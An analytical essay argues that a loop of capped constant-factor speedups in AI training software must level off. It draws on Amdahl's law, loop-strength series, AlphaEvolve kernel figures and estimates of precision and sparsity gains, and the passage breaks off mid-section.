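# Why capped speedups cannot by themselves sustain a self-improvement feedback loop

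## Speedups, learning methods and the self-improvement loop

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. This was pure speculation for decades, but it is now partly ordinary practice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop for researchers, forecasters and policy experts, says that leading AI companies already use their own best models to develop new ones. Some participants expected progress to speed up sharply, while others expected an early plateau.

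Whether a self-improvement loop can sustain itself depends largely on what kind of improvement the systems find. An AI system might speed up its own calculations and use the freed compute to search for further speedups. If there are only so many speedups to find, and each has a maximum, the process seems likely to slow and eventually stop. A system that keeps finding new ways to learn may not face this limit. Judging either claim requires some idea of what a training run computes.

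### Training, and where the computation goes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern of calculations that uses them, called the architecture. Training sets the parameters. The computer predicts each next word fragment in a passage of text and scores the error with a formula called the training objective. It then works backwards through the same calculations to find whether a slightly higher or lower value for each parameter would have reduced the error. A rule called the optimizer uses this information to adjust each parameter slightly. The cycle repeats over billions or trillions of word fragments. Developers usually add a further stage, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success.

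Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every word fragment, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion fragments needs roughly 6 × 10²² operations. How long that takes depends on the chips and on their kernels, the small programs that carry out the arithmetic. A chip with a poor kernel spends much of its time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory.

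Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to final training runs, which produce the finished models. The other 90% was experimental compute, meaning training that did not directly affect the weights of any public product. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies. Companies also use computation for inference, which is the running of finished models, including the AI systems that write research code. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research spending that goes to inference. So when a company makes its computation cheaper, most of the benefit probably goes to the search for better models, where it could feed a self-improvement loop.

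### Two kinds of improvement

A constant-factor speedup divides the resources a fixed computation needs by a number that does not grow with the size of the problem or the model. Suppose an engineer rewrites a kernel so that the chip sits idle less, and the same multiplication gives the same output in two-thirds of the time. The gain is a factor of 1.5 for both small and large models. A speedup's ceiling is the largest total speedup it could ever give. For a kernel, the ceiling can be close. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. A stack of speedups is all the constant-factor speedups available for one fixed computation, taken together.

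A learning method, such as an architecture, optimizer or training objective, is a way of turning data and computation into ability. Suppose a researcher replaces the optimizer. Each step takes about as much computation as before but improves the model more, so the new model matches the old one after half the text. Trained on all the text, it ends up better than the old one. By contrast, a faster kernel produces the same model from the same text in less time.

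One way to tell a speedup from a learning method is to train with and without the change, using the same data and the same number of steps, and compare the finished models. Many real changes belong in both categories. Arithmetic with fewer digits makes each operation faster by a fixed factor, but it also changes the rounding and therefore what the model learns. An architecture that uses only some of its parameters for each word fragment reduces the computation per step, but it also changes the model. A speedup can also make a learning method practical, for instance when a faster kernel makes it feasible to train on whole books instead of short passages.

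Getting the same output with less work does not guarantee that the speedup is capped. For example, some matrix multiplication algorithms split the matrices into blocks and use seven block multiplications instead of eight. They save again each time they split the blocks further, so the saving grows with the size of the matrices. The answer is the same in exact arithmetic, but this improvement depends on scale, so it is not a constant-factor speedup.

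The usual measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. One simple version uses the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold gain by this measure from 2019 to 2026. Better kernels and better optimizers both shorten training time, but the measure does not separate their contributions.

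### The loop, step by step

A feedback loop is an arrangement in which an improvement raises the capacity to make the next improvement. Take a laboratory with a fixed number of chips:

1. A person or an AI system finds a way to make the software more efficient.
2. Each experiment now costs less, so the same chips run more of them. AI researchers run on chips too, so the laboratory can also run more AI researchers.
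3. The extra experiments and the extra researchers turn up further improvements.
4. Those improvements lower the cost again, and the cycle restarts.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) models the second step by treating the amount of AI labour as the available computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Under this simplification, which he takes from recent economic models, doubling the efficiency on the same chips doubles the labour.

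Nothing in that product makes the researchers cleverer. A loop of this kind yields more workers or faster ones, so Ord calls it a labour explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) similarly distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and argues that either could in principle happen without the other. Learning methods add a second path round the loop because they can yield a more capable model, which may choose better experiments as well as run more of them.

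The loop also has to repeat. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) gives the example of a compiler (a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions) that optimizes itself. The compiler becomes faster but gains no new optimizations, so a second pass improves nothing. Yudkowsky compares this to a person who buys a single bond and spends the interest, so their income rises once and never compounds. A commenter on the essay added that even a true loop, in which each factor encourages the next, need not produce accelerating growth.

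In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw a distinction similar, but not identical, to the one between speedups and learning methods. They separate bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside measure, from open-ended self-improvement, where it also changes the measure or the process by which it improves. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed in the bounded group. A search for faster kernels, scored by running time, is bounded in their sense. A search for better optimizers, scored by a fixed error measure, is also bounded, even though it finds learning methods.

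### Good's explosion and the strength of the loop

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an "explosion" would follow once a machine could design a better machine. In the well-known version, a 1965 article, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

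Good's argument establishes that the machine could improve on human designs, but not how large the next improvement would be, or the one after that, so his word "unquestionably" is too strong. Yudkowsky takes the prospect of an explosion seriously, but in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he treats the size of these returns as the central open question. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point directly against Good, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input limits the loop.

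Yudkowsky frames the question with a number from nuclear physics, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. The number, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the first reactor in stages. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose after each pull and then levelled off at a new value. Once k passed 1, the level kept rising, and at k = 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes.

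The same number can describe a software loop. Let a first improvement be worth *g*, and let every gain cause a further gain *k* times as large. The total is

*S* = *g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + *k*³*g* + …

Multiplying every term by *k* gives the same series without its first term, *g*. The total, *S*, therefore satisfies *kS* = *S* − *g*, so *S* = *g*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is between 0 and 1. The gains are logarithmic, so they add across rounds, whereas ordinary percentage gains would multiply. A logarithmic gain of 10% multiplies efficiency by about 1.11. If *k* is 0.5 and the first gain is 10%, the next gains are 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of 20%.

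| Loop strength *k* | Total from a first gain of 10% (logarithmic) | Efficiency multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 2.72 |
| 0.99 | 1,000% | about 22,000 |
| 1 or more | no finite total | no bound |

In the last rows, raising *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the outcome from less than a tripling to a factor of thousands. This makes it hard to forecast from a measured value of *k*, which probably can't be measured precisely enough. Ord warns that behaviour near such borderlines is extremely sensitive, while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy.

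*Correction: the sentence above contains a slip. It should read: "Between 0.9 and 0.99 the outcome changes from less than a tripling to a factor of thousands, and nobody can measure *k* that finely: Ord warns that behaviour near such borderlines is extremely sensitive, while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy."*

The series also makes three simplifications. It adds up only the gains that follow from a single initial improvement, but a laboratory whose staff find a new 10% improvement every year will keep improving at any value of *k*; with *k* at 0.5, the loop only doubles what they achieve. It also ignores how long each round takes. Finally, it holds *k* constant, whereas in a real loop *k* may start above 1 and fall as the easy improvements run out, either because ideas become scarcer or because of Amdahl's limit, the bound set by the part of a process that nobody has sped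 up.

### Three outcomes

People who disagree about self-improvement often have different curves in mind.

A self-improvement loop levels off when its total gain approaches a ceiling, which may be low or enormously high. Ord writes that the ceiling could come from limits such as those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and that progress could stall well before the limits of intelligence itself.

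A loop can also grow without limit but ever more slowly. If each round's gain is half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%), the gains never add up to more than 20%. If the gain is instead 10% divided by the number of the round (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), the total reaches about 52% after a hundred rounds and 144% after a million, and eventually passes any figure. The gains shrink towards zero in both cases, so shrinking gains impose a ceiling only if they shrink fast enough.

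A January 2018 blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes a version of this outcome and disputes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chess programs' ratings had climbed in nearly a straight line for thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. If machine design works the same way, so that the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time *T* grows roughly as *T* log *T*. It would keep rising without limit, but its yearly growth would fall from about 15% in the eleventh year to about 1% in the hundred-and-first. The chess comparison is suggestive at best, since a rating is itself a logarithmic scale, and Ord observes that the same record looks exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

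Acceleration is a stronger condition than either. It requires the growth rate itself to rise, for example from 10% one month to 20% the next, then 30%. Steady exponential growth, at the same percentage every month, is the borderline case. Ord shows that if each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can outpace every exponential and still be finite at every moment. Acceleration therefore does not require capability to reach infinity at some date, as it does in some models.

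From here on, "sustaining the loop" means the last of these, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. In this case, the growth rate keeps rising even though outside inputs such as people and hardware stay fixed. The inputs must stay fixed because increasing them can also speed up progress. The paper cites an estimate that the computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so rapid progress alone cannot show that software improvements are driving further improvements.

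A burst of acceleration does not show that a feedback loop will sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which a loop meets the condition for a while and then fails it. This can happen when AI systems improve only one part of the software and that part nears its ceiling.

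## The case that capped speedups converge

A short proof supports the claim that a loop of capped speedups must level off. It concerns a laboratory that keeps running one fixed computation, such as training a given model on a given text, and it has four premises:

1. The stack is finite. Only a limited number of speedups exist for that computation.
2. The ceilings are fixed. Each speedup has a largest possible value, and nothing the laboratory learns can raise it.
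3. The laboratory gets no more people and no more chips.
4. Speedups help research only by making computation cheaper. A larger speedup never slows research down, and a finite speedup makes research only finitely faster.

The conclusion is that both the total speedup and the research speed it supports approach limits. Most of the argument is needed to show that many separately capped speedups have a capped total.

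### Amdahl's limit

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, made the basic point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose a job takes one hour, and an engineer speeds up one part of it by a factor *s*. That part used to take a share *p* of the hour and now takes *p*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. The speedup of the whole job is the old time divided by the new time:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

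As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero but 1 − *p* stays the same, so *S* can approach 1/(1 − *p*) but never exceed it. If the part took 90% of the hour, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole job 5.3 times, making it a hundred times faster speeds up the job 9.2 times, and making it infinitely fast would speed up the job 10 times.

In Amdahl's version one part of the job cannot shrink at all. A more realistic assumption is that every part can shrink somewhat and no part can shrink to nothing. Split the computation into *n* components, where component *i* takes a share *p*ᵢ of the original cost and engineers can at best reduce it to a fraction *f*ᵢ of what it was, with *f*ᵢ above zero. Whatever anyone does, component *i* still costs at least *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. Adding these up gives the lowest possible total cost, and therefore

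*S* ≤ 1 / (*p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ)

Here is an example with invented figures.

| Component | Share of cost | Lowest fraction it can reach | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 70% | 0.5 | 35% |
| Moving data | 20% | 0.2 | 4% |
| Everything else | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 47% |

The ceiling is 1/0.47, or about 2.13. If engineers somehow made data movement free, it would rise only to 2.33.

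The formula does not include the number of tweaks, so small gains cannot compound without end. A ceiling of 2.13 leaves room for only 75 gains of 1% on the whole job, whereas a thousand such gains would multiply to a factor of about 21,000. An engineer may well find a thousand tweaks that each save 1% when tried alone, but they will overlap or apply to components that have already shrunk.

Some speedups work at different layers and do multiply, because each one reduces the running time the others leave. In another invented example, better kernels can speed up the whole job by at most 2.5 times, a better compiler by at most 2 and better scheduling of jobs across machines by at most 1.3. Together they can speed it up by at most 2.5 × 2 × 1.3 = 6.5 times. If the kernels cover only 80% of the job, Amdahl's formula reduces their 2.5 to 1.92 and the total to 5. If the compiler already makes some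 of the optimizations that a hand-written kernel would, the two together give less than 2.5 × 2, so the product is only an upper bound. The proof requires only that ceilings exist, whatever their actual values.

### A kernel from AlphaEvolve

A result from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, illustrates the limit. In this system, language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next proposals. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's main family of models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The change concerned how the chip carries out the multiplication, so it is an almost pure constant-factor speedup.

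These two numbers are enough to estimate how much of the training time the kernel took. A kernel running at 1.23 times its old speed needs 1/1.23 of its old time, which saves 18.7%. That saving came to 1% of the total training time, so the kernel's share was 0.01/0.187, or about 5.35%. By Amdahl's law, a kernel that took no time at all would speed up training by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.0535), or only about 5.65%.

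"23%" could also mean that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, which would make the share 4.3% and the limit about 4.5%. Google DeepMind's wording ("sped up") fits the first reading better, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) also treats the figure as an average gain in kernel speed. Rounding affects the estimate more than the choice of reading does. A reduction reported as 1% could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, which puts the kernel's share between 2.7% and 8% and the limit between 2.7% and 8.7%. The 23% is also an average, so the versions of the kernel that Gemini uses most may have gained more or less.

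Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was sceptical of much of the publicity around the system. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he called the efficiency gains impressive but said Google had released too little information to evaluate them in depth. The 5.3% is therefore a rough inference from two rounded numbers, and it applies to only one of the many kernels used in training.

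Google DeepMind reported two more gains at the same time. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. If that applies equally to Gemini's training, the two layers multiply to a speedup of about 1.017. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word fragment to the others, by up to 32.5%. That figure can't be converted into an overall speedup without knowing what share of the total running time the kernel takes, which is a common problem with headline numbers for kernels.

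Newer figures don't change this conclusion much. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It does report that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models while improving its quality, so that change probably involved more than speedups. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an automated system that made kernels 1.5 to 2 times faster in one case study on production workloads. That is a much bigger gain than 23%, but doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 5.3% of training time would save only about 2.7% of the total.

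### Closing the loop

The total speedup *S* never exceeds *M*, the ceiling of the whole stack. It also never falls, because the laboratory keeps its best version of the software. A quantity that never falls and never exceeds a fixed number must approach a limit, so *S* converges to *M* or something lower.

*S* therefore cannot keep growing at any steady rate, however small. With a ceiling of 6.5, steady growth of 10% a year (measured logarithmically) would reach the ceiling in 19 years, and growth of 1% a year would reach it in 187. With people and chips held fixed, research speed depends only on *S*, so it can never exceed its speed at *S* = *M*.

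Nothing in it depends on how clever the searcher is, or on how strongly one improvement leads to the next. Even a loop whose strength *k* starts well above 1 has to stop. But it can accelerate for a while first, as a simple model shows. Suppose the laboratory finds speedups at a rate proportional to its current research speed, which is proportional to *S*, and also proportional to the room left below the ceiling:

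growth rate of *S* = 0.1 × *S* × ln(*M*/*S*)

| Total speedup *S* | Yearly growth rate (logarithmic) with a ceiling of 6.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7% |
| 2 | 23.6% |
| 2.4 | 23.9% |
| 4 | 19.4% |
| 6 | 4.8% |
| 6.4 | 1.0% |

The growth rate rises at first because faster research finds speedups sooner. It peaks when the total speedup reaches *M*/*e* (where *e* is about 2.72), then falls towards zero as the remaining speedups run out. The rise is mild when *M* is 6.5, but when *M* is 1,000 the growth rate climbs 53-fold before it falls, and most of the thousandfold speedup arrives in a sudden burst.

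The proof rules out endless acceleration from capped speedups alone. The premises allow a ceiling of two or of a million, so the proof does not show that the effect is small, slow or safe to ignore.

Some writers build this distinction into their definitions. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where one system helps to build the next, and the new system needs less effort to achieve another improvement of similar size. Its criterion for recursive self-improvement also requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. A stack of capped speedups can supply recursive gain for several generations, but not indefinitely. Chen and colleagues likewise treat "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as separate claims.

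### What a constant multiplier changes

By the end of the process, the laboratory's research runs at some fixed multiple of its old speed. If every step of the research speeds up equally, even a very large multiple can't push it into a different kind of growth.

Suppose that capability without any speedup follows a curve *y*(*t*), and that its rate of improvement depends only on its current level. Multiplying that rate by a constant *c* at every level gives the curve *y*(*ct*), which passes through the same levels but reaches each one in 1/*c* of the time. If the multiplier instead rises from 1 to 6.5 along the way, then after *t* years the laboratory has made as much progress as it would have made unaided in between *t* and 6.5*t* years. If capability would have levelled off without the speedup, it will still do so at the same height.

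*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models capability *I* as improving at a rate *aI*ᵖ. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if *p* is above 1, but never does if *p* is 1 or less and *a* stays bounded. A capped speedup multiplies *a* by a bounded number and does not change *p*. The table starts with *I* = 1 and *a* = 0.1 per year, then applies the illustrative speedup of 6.5.

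| *p* | Growth rate as capability rises | Years to quadruple, unaided | Years to quadruple, 6.5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 20 | 3.1 |
| 1 | Stays constant | 13.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | Rises | 7.5 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the exponent alone makes capability infinite at year 10. The speedup brings that date forward to about year 1.5.

These changes in timing are large, and timing may matter more than shape to anyone who has to respond to them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the point with an AI system that thinks 100 times faster than a human researcher and so could fit a year of step-by-step insight into a few days. People would see a rapid takeoff, even though progress would be as slow as before when measured in the system's own thinking time.

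Real research also has steps that faster software does not speed up. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that physical work such as manufacturing better chips cannot speed up arbitrarily, and they expect this to dampen self-improvement. By Amdahl's law, any such step limits the speedup of the whole research process, so *c* will be smaller than the speedup in computation.

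*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a more general result. Its model compares two effects of a small improvement in AI capability. The gain, *g*, is how much the improvement raises the productivity of later research. The hardening, *σ*, is how much it lowers that productivity because the easier discoveries are gone. The ratio *g*/*σ* plays the same role as *k*, with the same threshold at 1.

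If the gain feeds back without delay, a small extra improvement *ξ* changes at the rate

d*ξ*/d*t* = *v*(*g* − *σ*)*ξ*

where *v* is the speed at which capability is already advancing. More computation, money or effort raises *v*. But *v* multiplies the gain and the hardening alike, so it cannot change which of them is larger. Burtsev concludes that higher research throughput can speed up progress without moving the threshold for self-amplification.

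If an improvement takes a time *τ* to lead to better research, the growth rate of the disturbance also cannot exceed ln(*g*/*σ*)/*τ*, which it approaches as throughput rises. For example, if *g*/*σ* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, an extra improvement would take at least ten months to double, however many experiments the laboratory ran.

In Burtsev's equation, the underlying throughput comes from outside the loop, so the threshold result shows only that raw speed does not by itself tip a process into self-amplification. A speedup that AI systems find and reinvest in research is part of the gain, so it could raise the ratio above 1. Burtsev also notes that extra computation may change the feedback itself, for instance by shortening the development cycle. The argument therefore still needs the ceilings to rule out a self-sustaining loop made of speedups.

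An economic model offers a different way to see what a cap does to the loop. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) counts the human researchers, *L*, and the automated research labour that a fixed set of chips can supply, *X*, in the same units. Total research capacity can never exceed *L* + *X*. Leaving aside a discount for duplicated work, the growth rate of AI technology is then at most a constant times

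(*L* + *X*)/*A*ᵝ

where *A* is the level of technology and *β*, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *X* stops growing, the top of the fraction is fixed while the bottom keeps rising, and the growth rate falls towards zero.

Tadepalli uses "efficiency" to mean more than constant-factor speedup, since it includes doing the same task better. Capping all efficiency is therefore a stronger assumption than capping the speedups from kernels and compilers. In the same model, even unlimited efficiency is not enough by itself to sustain the feedback loop, because tasks that only people can do eventually limit research.

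### Growth spurts and a finite frontier

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe can end long before the whole stack runs out. Their model has two processes that are both necessary, and whose computing costs add. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so overall efficiency *A* satisfies

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

AI systems improve *A*₂ but not *A*₁. Suppose each process initially accounts for half the cost, so *A*₁ and *A*₂ are both 2 and *A* is 1.

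| *A*₂ multiplied by | Overall efficiency *A* | Effect on *A* of a further 1% rise in *A*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0% |

This is Amdahl's limit again, with the two halves of the job written as efficiencies. Cunningham and colleagues add the effect on the feedback loop. The last column is the share of overall cost that the AI-assisted process still accounts for. As that share shrinks, each improvement in *A*₂ raises overall efficiency by less, so it does less to improve the AI systems that have to find the next one.

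In this model, acceleration sustains itself when three terms add up to more than 1: the effect of *A*₂'s own level on how fast it improves, the feedback through AI capability, and the change in the pass-through from *A*₂ to *A*. As *A*₂ outgrows *A*₁, the second term shrinks to zero and the third approaches −1, so the first would eventually have to exceed 2. The comparable figure in industries from agriculture to semiconductors is well below 1, so a spurt of this kind very probably ends. Even if it didn't, *A* could not pass *A*₁.

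The stall is not permanent if AI systems start improving *A*₁ as well. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as choosing architectures. If that is right, the early gains will come disproportionately from the parts with nearby ceilings, and a sharp burst of progress in kernels would be weak evidence about later progress.

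Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion without splitting the software into parts. Suppose that within one research paradigm capability *x* cannot pass a frontier *X*, and that the productivity of direct research falls in proportion to (1 − *x*/*X*)ᵝ. The hardening is then *β*/(*X* − *x*), which grows without limit as *x* approaches *X*. If the gain stays bounded, the ratio of gain to hardening, *g*/*σ*, must therefore approach zero. With *X* at 1, *β* at 2 and the gain held at 3, the ratio starts at 1.5 when *x* is 0, falls below 1 after a third of the way to the frontier, and is 0.15 at nine tenths of the way.

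The same paper illustrates how much can happen under a fixed ceiling. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80% of the way there. Burtsev uses illustrative parameters, setting the pace without feedback so that the halfway mark arrives in 2050.

| Strength of the feedback | Years to general intelligence | Years from there to superintelligence |
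|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak, ratio always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Strongest case | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The frontier is the same in all three rows. Even feedback too weak ever to amplify itself brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the strongest case, nearly everything happens at once, and then the ratio collapses, as the theorem requires. These are not forecasts, since nobody has measured the parameters, but they show that capped speedups can converge and still make a substantial difference.

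### A compiler that compiles itself

Yudkowsky's self-optimizing compiler is the purest case of a speedup applied to the thing that produced it. It stops improving after one pass because an optimizing compiler must preserve what a program does. Yudkowsky raises an objection to this in *Recursion, Magic* (2008). The compiler might have more possible optimizations to search through than it has time for, and stop when its time is up. A faster compiler would then get further through the search and produce a better result on the next pass.

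He doubts that this helps much. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the benefit of extra searching is proportional to speed (an assumption he calls unrealistic), later passes bring the total speedup to 24%, then 24.8%, approaching a limit of 25%. The arithmetic is correct. Each pass gives a speed of 1 plus 0.2 times the previous speed, and 1.25 is the only speed that this rule leaves unchanged. This is the earlier series with *k* = 0.2.

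But the compiler stops at 25% because its feedback is weak, not because of a ceiling like the one in the proof. The calculation includes no ceiling, so with 1.2 in place of 0.2 the successive speeds would be 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on without end. The finite space of optimizations would stop this stronger version, because the compiler would eventually have time to search all of it. Yudkowsky's example shows that a loop of speedups can fizzle well below its ceiling, and the ceiling argument covers the loops that don't fizzle.

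Yudkowsky also discusses EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s and applied to problems from war games to circuit design. It worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. It was therefore free of the compiler's main restriction, but its progress still stalled. He attributes this to a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. EURISKO shows that a system that falls outside the proof's premises can still stop improving.

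According to a summary of Yudkowsky's follow-up essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a capable process applied to itself should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosive rise. A finite series of capped speedups with a high combined limit allows both, first the rise and then the flatline.

### Two premises to deny

The mathematics is simple enough that a critic has to dispute the premises. The argument depends mostly on two of them, that the stack is finite and that the ceilings are fixed.

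If new layers of speedup keep appearing, the total speedup has a limit only if the gains shrink fast enough, as with the rounds of a loop. Suppose the gain from each layer is 1 divided by the layer's number, so that the layers give factors of 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on. The product after a hundred layers is 101, and it grows without limit as more layers are added, even though each layer has a ceiling and so does any finite set of them.

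A fixed computation seems unlikely to supply layers forever, so the more plausible objection to the finite stack is that the computation changes. A new architecture brings new operations, which need new kernels, and some of the old savings start over. Burtsev allows that a new architecture, training method or theoretical insight can move the frontier outward, and that a series of them could produce several separate bursts of self-amplification. He therefore presents the finite-frontier result as applying only within one research paradigm.

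Improvements whose savings grow with scale pose a different challenge to the fixed ceilings. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method in that setting needed 49. That saves 2%, but like other block methods, it saves again each time it splits a larger matrix further. Davis gives the resulting running time as proportional to *n*^2.792 for matrices *n* entries wide, against about *n*^2.807 for the older method. After ten rounds of splitting, on matrices about a million entries wide, the older method needs 23% more multiplications than the new one.

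Davis doubts that this method has practical value. It multiplies complex numbers, and each complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones, so on ordinary matrices it could need from 50 to 144 multiplications instead of 48. For matrices of any given size, the saving is also finite, since even a perfect method has to read every entry. The premise fails only if the matrices keep getting larger. A laboratory that uses the saved computation to train larger models comes close to meeting that condition, and then no single ceiling applies to the whole sequence of models it trains.

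## How much room the ceilings leave

The convergence proof allows a ceiling of any finite size, so a critic can accept it and still expect something close to an explosion. If AI labour equals computation times efficiency, as Ord assumes for simplicity, a thousandfold speedup would make a laboratory's 1,000 AI researchers equivalent to a million on the same chips, and it would hardly matter that growth had to stop eventually.

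So the argument needs numbers. The starting point here is a training run on current chips that stores its numbers in 16 bits.

### Idle chips

Every chip has a peak speed, the most operations per second its circuits can perform. Utilization is the share of that peak used for useful training arithmetic, and it can't exceed 100%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main training of a recent language model, or 18% counting the slow periods after restarts. Raising utilization from 21% to 100% would make training 4.8 times faster.

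That run was not unusually wasteful. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that training on a group of large clusters at the chipmaker NVIDIA averaged about 20% over two weeks, against a healthy range of 35–50%. Such figures can be wrong. Software reported 54% for one job on 288 chips, but it had miscounted the model's operations, and hardware counters showed 26%.

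Single kernels get much closer to peak speed than whole training runs do. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes an attention kernel that reaches 1,787 trillion operations per second on an NVIDIA B200. Published peaks for chips of that generation range from 2,250 to 2,500 trillion, so the kernel runs at 71% to 79% of peak. An entire training run at 79% would be 3.8 times faster than one at 21%.

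### Fewer bits

Chips multiply numbers faster when the numbers have fewer bits. Training has moved from 32 bits per number to 16, then 8, and now 4 in some runs. Going from 32 bits to 1 takes five halvings, and 4-bit training has used three of them. If each halving doubles the speed, a 16-bit run can gain a factor of 4 by going to 4 bits and a factor of 16 by going to 1.

Models trained in 4-bit arithmetic come close to matching those trained at higher precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that trained on 10 trillion word fragments in 4-bit arithmetic and closely tracked an 8-bit version. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues compared several methods on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. With the best method, the final training error was within 1.2% of the 16-bit result for the smaller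 model and within 0.81% for the larger one.

But that method kept the last 15% of the layers at 16 bits. When the researchers put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion text fragments. By Amdahl's law, if 85% of the work runs four times faster and 15% runs at the old speed, the whole job runs about 2.8 times faster.

Other parts of the chip can also cancel the gain. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) compares an NVIDIA chip with a newer one that has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed but the same amount of a crucial kind of on-chip memory. The attention kernel did not run 1.5 times faster on the newer chip, and in one setting it ran slightly slower.

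Below 4 bits the savings become more doubtful. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) treats a model with fewer bits per parameter as if it had fewer parameters. A 1-bit model would therefore have to be larger to match a higher-precision one, which uses up part of the saving. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) finds that, for a simple learning algorithm, low precision need not limit how far the error can fall, provided the model's width and training time both grow, but this growth also takes computation. A factor of 16 is therefore generous, and it would require chips that multiply 1-bit numbers sixteen times as fast as 16-bit ones.

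### Skipped operations

Many language models use only some of their parameters for each word fragment. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each fragment to a few of them. A model that uses 10% of its parameters for each fragment does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all.

Researchers disagree about how far the active share can usefully fall. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) tested active shares from 100% down to 0.8%. At every computing budget, the error kept falling as the share fell, and the savings grew with the budget. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) instead finds a best share, which falls from 40% for a model with 30 billion parameters to 22% for one with 671 billion. Those shares would reduce the arithmetic by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5.

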